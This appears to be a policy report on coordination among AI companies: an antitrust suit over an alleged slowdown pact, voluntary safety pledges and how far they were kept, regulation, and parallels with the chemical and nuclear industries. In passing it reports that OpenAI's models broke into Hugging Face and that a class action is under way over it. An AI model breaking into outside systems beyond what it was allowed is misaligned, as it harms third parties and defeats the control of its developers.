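Four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on September 18, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and they hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. In a single claim under section 1, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want triple damages and an order to stop.

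The plaintiffs rely on unusually public evidence, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptances. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and that they do not accuse the companies of faking their concern about safety. The engineers' case makes that accusation unnecessary. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives have met regularly in a working group since July, when employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier".

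The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. This seems to me the least persuasive part of the complaint.

Asking whether something is legal is not an admission that it is illegal, and companies would stop asking if courts treated it as one. The essay also describes coordinated limits as needing government support, which suggests that the companies had not yet adopted them.

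The companies' best defense is probably that nobody agreed to anything definite. Altman said he agreed with Amodei, but he committed only to admitting evaluators, which does not by itself slow development. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and public enthusiasm for an essay may not be enough. The working group would matter much more if its members had discussed release dates or how fast to train new models.

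The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. According to Levine, their theory is a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition. In a hypothetical case where the slowdown makes a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, each subscriber loses $24 a year. Ten million subscribers would lose $240 million, which a court would triple to $720 million. Real figures would be hard to find because nobody can observe the models that the companies would otherwise have built. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product on sale, but they say it has already changed the companies' incentives.

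By October 3 the plaintiffs had served all four companies. None had responded, and the court had not certified a class. The companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is scheduled for December 23. The suit could influence the companies well before any ruling, since their lawyers may advise them to stop meeting.

### Safer and riskier ways to cooperate

The legal risk depends on what competitors agree to, and much less on whether they call it safety. Applied to the release example, the case law suggests roughly the following:

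| What the companies do | Risk under section 1 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company promises to wait for its testers | Low | It has agreed nothing with a rival |
| Companies share safety research and reports of incidents | Low, if they leave out prices and release plans | They still compete on their products |
| An open body writes a testing standard that companies may adopt | Fairly low | It can improve products, but large firms could use it to exclude others |
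| Companies agree that none will release a model before testing is complete | Uncertain | It sets a minimum quality but also affects release dates |
| Companies agree on a maximum rate of improvement | High | It resembles a limit on output |

Yildirim reports that some legal experts think an industry-wide pause could count as an "output restriction". Sharing information carries much less legal risk. Lehane pointed to airlines, which may exchange sensitive information about safety, and the Obama administration issued guidance saying companies could share information about cyberattacks. Since 1984, companies that notify the government of a joint research project have faced ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust case over it.

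Standards are safer from antitrust suits when companies cannot control the vote. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to protect the steel conduit makers from an antitrust suit. If the leading AI developers wrote a testing standard that only they could afford to meet, a smaller developer might bring a similar claim.

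Each company can admit embedded evaluators without consulting its rivals, but the same organisation may work inside several companies and learn their release plans. If it passed those plans between them, it could help them coordinate. Evaluators could avoid most of this risk by reporting safety findings to the public or the government and keeping commercial plans confidential.

Companies that jointly punish a rival for breaking a norm face a more serious antitrust risk. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. They ran their own tribunals and fined members who broke the rules. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful, even though the designers said they were fighting piracy. AI companies that jointly cut off a careless developer's access to chips or cloud computing might face the same objection. A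 single supplier that decided on its own not to serve the developer would be in a stronger legal position.

So section 1 leaves the most room for promises that a company makes alone, but competition makes these the hardest to keep when they are expensive. Amodei believes that such promises can still spread. In his November essay, he describes asking people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. After a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that appeal to scarce engineers, and it involves no agreement between rivals. But Amodei is describing his own company, and losing a few candidates is unlikely to persuade a rival to give up three months of sales.

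### Whether to exempt safety agreements

An antitrust exemption would let companies discuss restraint without risking triple damages. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff put forward in July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would make cooperation on safety easier by offering AI companies some antitrust protection. Supporters can argue that a company's lawyers may forbid even lawful conversations if the penalty for misjudging them is large enough. And if the danger from AI is as great as Amodei thinks, the public could lose far more from the lack of a safety agreement than subscribers would lose from slower upgrades.

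Critics doubt the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thinks they want barriers that protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but smaller rivals are also among the first to suffer when large firms write the rules. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer in *Buist*, told Huamani that AI could escape human control if self-serving private agreements between powerful companies governed its safety.

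Outsiders would struggle to tell a useful agreement from a cartel by looking at profits. In the earlier two-firm game, both firms earned more profit when both waited for their testers, partly because they sold a more reliable product, so customers would have benefited too. But profits would also rise if the firms spent less on research and kept charging the same price. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself at all, even if its leaders are sincere in their beliefs.

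Others think companies can do most of the useful work without an exemption. Lehane said he did not expect OpenAI to need one. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and recommends structured safety talks in the meantime. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter would not stop customers from suing.

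In 1998 Congress granted a narrow antitrust exemption that let companies cooperate to fix the Year 2000 problem, the fear that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. The exemption did not cover agreements to boycott anyone, divide markets, or fix prices or output, and it ended in July 2001. A similar law for AI would protect conversations about incidents and test results, but probably not an agreement to cap the rate of progress.

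A broader exemption could permit such a cap, but only under American law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI companies that sell in Europe would have to consider the same antitrust rules.

If the government set the limit, companies could slow down by obeying the law, without an agreement among themselves. They can lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law generally does not forbid competitors from jointly petitioning the government. Amodei's November proposals would take this approach. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require the leading developers to undergo independent audits. But in September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that getting anything done soon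 would be "challenging".

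## Joint pledges by AI companies and how far they were kept

With no federal law likely soon, American presidents have mostly asked AI companies to make joint promises. President Biden obtained a set of promises in 2023. Sixteen companies from several countries later made a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul, and President Trump obtained another set of promises in September 2026. Only the 2023 promises are old enough for anyone to have checked them thoroughly.

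### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple in 2024. All of them made essentially the same eight commitments, which were to last until laws covered the same issues. Some called for outside oversight but, as PBS reported at the time, didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

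The promises also covered only some new models. The July version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model without doing any of the promised tests. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text. For each company and indicator, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations independently and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

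Companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. But they also build many of the leading models and so have more tests to report, which may explain their scores better than membership does.

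| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders test models by attacking them | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
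| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The highest average was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies got credit for this without making any audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. The lowest average was for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper's abstract gives this average as 17% because the paper gives Palantir no credit in one place and full credit in another.

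The testing commitment is closest to the norm in the release example. Eight of the sixteen companies had published evidence of using outside testers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the risks listed in the pledge, which range from biological weapons to discrimination. None of the indicators measures whether a company waited for the results.

### Whether companies kept the promises that suited them

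Companies seem to have kept the easy and flattering parts of the pledge more often than the rest. All sixteen described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five published safety evaluations. All sixteen had also joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving a government institute access to their models.

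The commitment to protect model weights is an exception to this pattern. It got the lowest score, even though companies have a strong commercial reason to stop anyone stealing their most valuable product. Companies probably do protect their weights but avoid describing how, since a description could help a thief.

The study's main acknowledged weakness is that it counted only published evidence, although just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publicizing it. However, eight companies scored zero on rewarding people who report flaws. Secrecy is a poor explanation for those scores, because a reward can't attract anyone who hasn't heard of it.

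The scores can also be too high. The companies wrote all the evidence themselves, and the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The scores also do not show what companies would have done without the pledge, and some of these practices were already common among the leading developers.

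The study provides decent evidence on one of the three tests, whether companies followed the norms they had adopted. It provides none on the third test, because nobody recorded what any company gave up to keep a promise.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included most of the leading American AI companies, along with Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. xAI also signed, though it had not signed the White House commitments.

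Under the Seoul pledge, each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the intolerable level. On paper, this is stricter than the norm in the release example, which only calls for a company to wait.

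Several companies published their frameworks just before the deadline. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had published frameworks and that Google DeepMind had updated an existing one. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with such policies, including ten of the original sixteen. The other six were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute. xAI had published only a draft and promised to replace it within three months. It missed that date and published the final version in August.

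Ten of the sixteen companies published, which is a fairly good result for a promise without a penalty. The deadline probably helped, since journalists could see on the day who had published. The contents were weaker. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated several leading developers' risk management in July 2025. Anthropic scored highest with 35%, and xAI got 18%.

People have also disagreed about whether companies broke the pledge. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking it by publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks it can't contain.

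### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on their general conduct, so it also covers companies that signed no pledges. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that seven outside experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition, using 37 indicators in six domains. TIC's en la Web's *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (2026) reports that Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

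Anthropic led five of the six domains, but the experts criticised it for "questionable military engagements". These included a reported link between its AI and a strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Krishan writes that when Bloomberg asked Amodei about this, he said he didn't know how the system had been used. He added that even that use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision. A company that can't see how customers use its model will struggle to keep any promise about that use.

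Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports on a review which found that the whole industry did badly on existential threats. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the review also found leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols".

The grades involve more judgement than the yes-or-no scores for the 2023 pledges, and they come from a campaigning organisation. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored higher than Meta in both assessments. The results agree partly because both assessments rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company would score badly in either.

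### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, were not among them. The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

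1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and oversee the response.

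The accord had no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said much the same. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The board committee may prove the most useful part, since directors who have received a report about a dangerous flaw can't easily say later that they didn't know. The accord also binds Meta and xAI, at least morally, to the same four layers as companies with better safety grades.

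The main objection is that a company could comply without becoming much safer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls and give it a narrow brief. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from strict standards, but she is right about the text. The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), has the auditor assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore confirm that testers got the two weeks the company intended to give them, even if they needed three months.

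Others object to relying on promises at all. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. In emails the newspaper had seen, executives asked for faster testing.

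The deadlines came two months later. A White House task force, which had adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, met the six companies on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed its internal team |
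| December 31, 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a timetable for its technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Held a board committee meeting on compliance (an aim only) |

These dates will at least let outsiders see who is late, as the Paris deadline did. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the accord remains voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to have the committee meet. By early December, none of the six was publicly known to have completed an audit under the accord.

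### The unpublished testing framework

The government has a separate arrangement for testing models, and its terms are secret. In June 2026 Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. The White House said it would not publish the framework, which was due in early August.

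De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that such reviews are reasonable and that the government should keep some tests classified. She objects that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers, what happens when the thirty days run out, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, or what the public will learn. She compares the framework with export controls on encryption, under which the government published the thresholds and kept its assessment methods secret.

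The framework is formally voluntary, and Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". But De Mooy thinks companies have probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying. While the group was writing the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's leading models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks.

A time-limited government review is the closest thing the United States has to the norm in the release example, and it may make models safer. But it can do little to establish a shared norm, because researchers can't criticise a company for missing a standard they haven't read, and companies can't easily reassure each other that they are meeting it.

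In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation released a letter in which 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers and encourage regulatory capture.

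### When a broken promise counts as deception

A voluntary pledge can gain legal force even if nobody intended it to. American law doesn't generally require companies to keep public promises, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. A company that falsely tells customers that outsiders test all of its models has arguably deceived them.

The FTC has used this power before to enforce an industry's own code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over claims that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Among other things, the FTC charged that Google had said it followed an advertising industry group's code but had not disclosed its practices as the code required. The payment equaled only a few hours of Google's revenue. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, and it could demand this payment only because Google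 was already under an order from an earlier privacy case.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As far as is publicly known, the FTC has not accused either company of breaking a particular promise. Stan reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the task force working with both companies on the accord. He may therefore hear about breaches early, but he could also be reluctant to discredit an agreement he helped to carry out.

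Deception law helps much more with the second test than with the third. It can punish a company that says it waits for its testers but secretly doesn't, whereas a company that openly announces it will stop waiting deceives nobody, at least from then on. Companies may also respond by promising less, or by wording their promises so loosely that nobody can show they broke them.

### When a court asks what careful companies do

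Someone harmed by an AI model can sue its developer for negligence, and the court then decides how much care was reasonable. Wildeford explains that courts often look at what similar companies do. A voluntary safety commitment can become an industry's best practice even if some companies never adopt it, and a victim can then cite it against a company that didn't follow it. For example, if four of the five leading developers always wait for outside testers, the fifth will have trouble explaining why it didn't.

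This gives companies that never signed a pledge a reason to follow it. It could also discourage leading companies from adopting strict practices, since those practices may later be used as evidence against them. If the whole industry is careless, a company can defend itself by pointing out that it did what everyone else does.

That defence doesn't always work. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so the crews could not hear the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new safety devices.

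No court is known to have applied this reasoning to a frontier developer's safety pledge. The class action over the Hugging Face break-in relies mainly on statutes. According to Duball, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating a computer-crime law and cite California's 2025 law on frontier AI to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its models acted autonomously.

### When a legislature copies the pledge

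Legislators can also write a voluntary practice into law, which avoids the uncertainty of waiting for a lawsuit. Wildeford says safety rules usually develop this way, after companies show that a practice is workable. He worries that AI may move too fast for this process.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, including a duty to assess and reduce the most serious risks from the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice gives detailed guidance on how to comply (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Companies that sign the code, published in July 2025, agree to write a safety framework much like the one promised at Seoul. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find qualified ones.

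OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. At OpenAI's recent revenue of $10 billion a quarter, the maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion, less than the $3 billion that a three-month wait might cost. But the Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost the company far more.

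Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the Act relies too much on the industry. Companies help write the standards and have a lot of discretion in applying them, which could weaken the limits on AI agents in particular. European governments have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as in education, until December 2027 or later, but the rules for general-purpose models are separate.

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, a 2024 bill that would have required annual outside audits, went well beyond what companies had promised. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed in September 2025 is much closer to the Seoul pledge. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also say how they use outside testers, but they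 don't have to use any.

California has copied one of the 2023 White House promises almost directly. The companies had agreed to develop tools that show whether their own systems made an image or recording. A state law scheduled to take effect in August 2026 requires large providers to offer such a tool for free. This was among the promises that companies had kept best, so the law probably requires little new from most of them.

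The 2025 law is a bigger change, because a company that ignores its own published framework now breaks the law. In the release example, a company whose framework promised to wait for its testers would have to do so or face a penalty. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, compared with the $3 billion at stake. The company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop the promise before its next release, or avoid the risk of a penalty by never making the promise.

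## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

AI companies made their first joint pledge to the White House in 2023, which is too recent to show what happens to such promises over decades. Chemical companies, nuclear utilities and airlines have run their own safety programmes for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

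In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The next year, a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia also leaked. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

A single company could do little about this by behaving well. Von Knebel's *Case Study* describes how Dow's Canadian branch compared public opinion at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres judged Dow separately from the rest of the industry, but people further away judged it by the industry's reputation.

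Canadian chemical companies launched a joint programme, Responsible Care, in 1985. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Trade associations rarely impose such conditions, because companies can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining. Nash, who studied several of these environmental codes, found them only in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe.

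Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed over 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies should organise but not the results they should achieve. For instance, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. A similar AI code might require every developer to have a testing programme but let each one choose the tests and the passing score.

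Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The board consisted of chemical company executives, who would have been punishing their peers, and antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could agree to impose on each other.

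### Whether members polluted less

American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987, so researchers could compare members of the programme with other companies. King and Lenox studied data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, but they were large, and members owned about a third of the facilities.

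King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with those they would expect from a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. But the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm or facility with itself over time. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

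The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over these years. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, but members did not. An association that published only its members' falling emissions could have presented the programme as a success.

King and Lenox suspected adverse selection, in which poor performers join a scheme to benefit from its reputation. Suppose customers will pay $10 extra for a product from a careful AI company, and taking care costs the company $6 per customer. A badge that only careful companies can display then earns them $4 per customer. But if careless companies can also get the badge and make up half of the members, customers who can't tell the members apart will pay only $5 extra. The careful companies now lose $1 per customer, so they have reason to stop taking care or leave, and the badge becomes worthless.

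The chemical industry fits this account only partly. The association imposed Responsible Care on existing members, so most of the dirty firms in the 1990 sample can't have joined to hide behind it. King and Lenox also found little sign that firms joining later were dirtier than the rest. A simpler explanation, which economists call moral hazard, fits the results at least as well. A member company could display the programme's name without doing the work.

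Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from the kind of firm that chose to join. They looked for reasons a firm might join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and its membership also covers its plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana then pollute more than similar plants owned by non-members, their own circumstances are unlikely to be the reason. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another.

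An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not, on average, reduce pollution relative to the number of employees. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms over the same years. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase offset nearly four years of decline. The estimate depends on the data and method, but neither version found the average reduction that members had promised.

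The programme also aimed to prevent accidents like the one at Bhopal. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, puts the cost of accidents to the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. It estimates that members had considerably fewer accidents than they would have had outside the programme, a much more favourable result than for pollution. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If AI companies behave similarly, a voluntary programme might do more to prevent spectacular failures than to prevent slow or hidden harms such as discrimination.

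### Adding outside auditors

The association changed the programme in the early 2000s. A representative told the Duke Chronicle that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 it required every member to be certified by an independent auditor, which *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* calls a major structural change.

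Andrew King, citing a federal report, has written that his work with Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he notes that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. Von Knebel more cautiously describes the evidence that the programme improved safety as mixed. The certificate covers a company's management system, so a company with good procedures can presumably earn it even if its emissions have not fallen. The audits in the September 2026 White House accord have a similar weakness.

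### How nuclear utilities police each other

In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside strict government rules. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

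Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. He found that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island, and that fear of unsafe utilities brought the industry together afterwards. The Price-Anderson Act also gave utilities a financial reason to worry about each other, because it makes the owners of all reactors help pay for a serious accident at any one of them. The blogger Devanney says this makes them each other's insurers.

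The institute's enforcement begins with inspection. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which in 2011 considered INPO as a model for oil companies, found that INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. After two weeks of preparation, the team spent two weeks at the plant, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked for problems in management as well as equipment. INPO now also collects data from plants between visits and writes up an "area for improvement" when it finds a large enough gap, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

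INPO inspectors who come from other plants know which shortcuts operators take, and they bring good ideas back to their own plants. INPO can also hire permanent experts because it matches industry salaries, which few regulators can do. Its budget for 2010 was $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors.

After the inspection, the plant gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner that evening, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that "when the CEO of INPO calls you, you call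 him back immediately".

A utility that ignored its peers would face embarrassment and escalating action by INPO. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) sets out the steps, starting with talks between INPO's chief executive and the utility's. INPO can then go to the utility's board and, finally, suspend the utility's membership, though as of 2007 it had never needed to.

Suspension from INPO is a serious threat because it could affect a utility's insurance. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage at their sites. It can see INPO's grades and charges lower premiums for plants with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight. The oil spill commission expected that in practice the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover, though no utility had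 tried to leave.

The last step belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public regulator that can close a plant. Rees called it a "gorilla in the closet". INPO keeps its grades confidential but tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, so something like Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid backs the peers' requests.

All of these steps were used at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded poorly to repeated inspections and letters. After peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The case established INPO's reputation,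 but it took a government order to stop the reactors.

### How much INPO achieved

In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have made by running constantly at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007, according to INPO, the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

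INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and later changes in electricity markets gave many owners stronger reasons to keep plants running. Every utility joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to isolate INPO's effect by modelling it, and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

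Utilities probably also had a financial reason to cooperate. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs at 91% of capacity instead of 63% produces about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year, worth over $120 million at an illustrative price of $50 each. A well-run nuclear plant is usually both safer and more profitable, because the faults that threaten safety also stop it from producing electricity. But an AI company that waits three months for its testers gets a more useful model only if they find faults that would have bothered customers.

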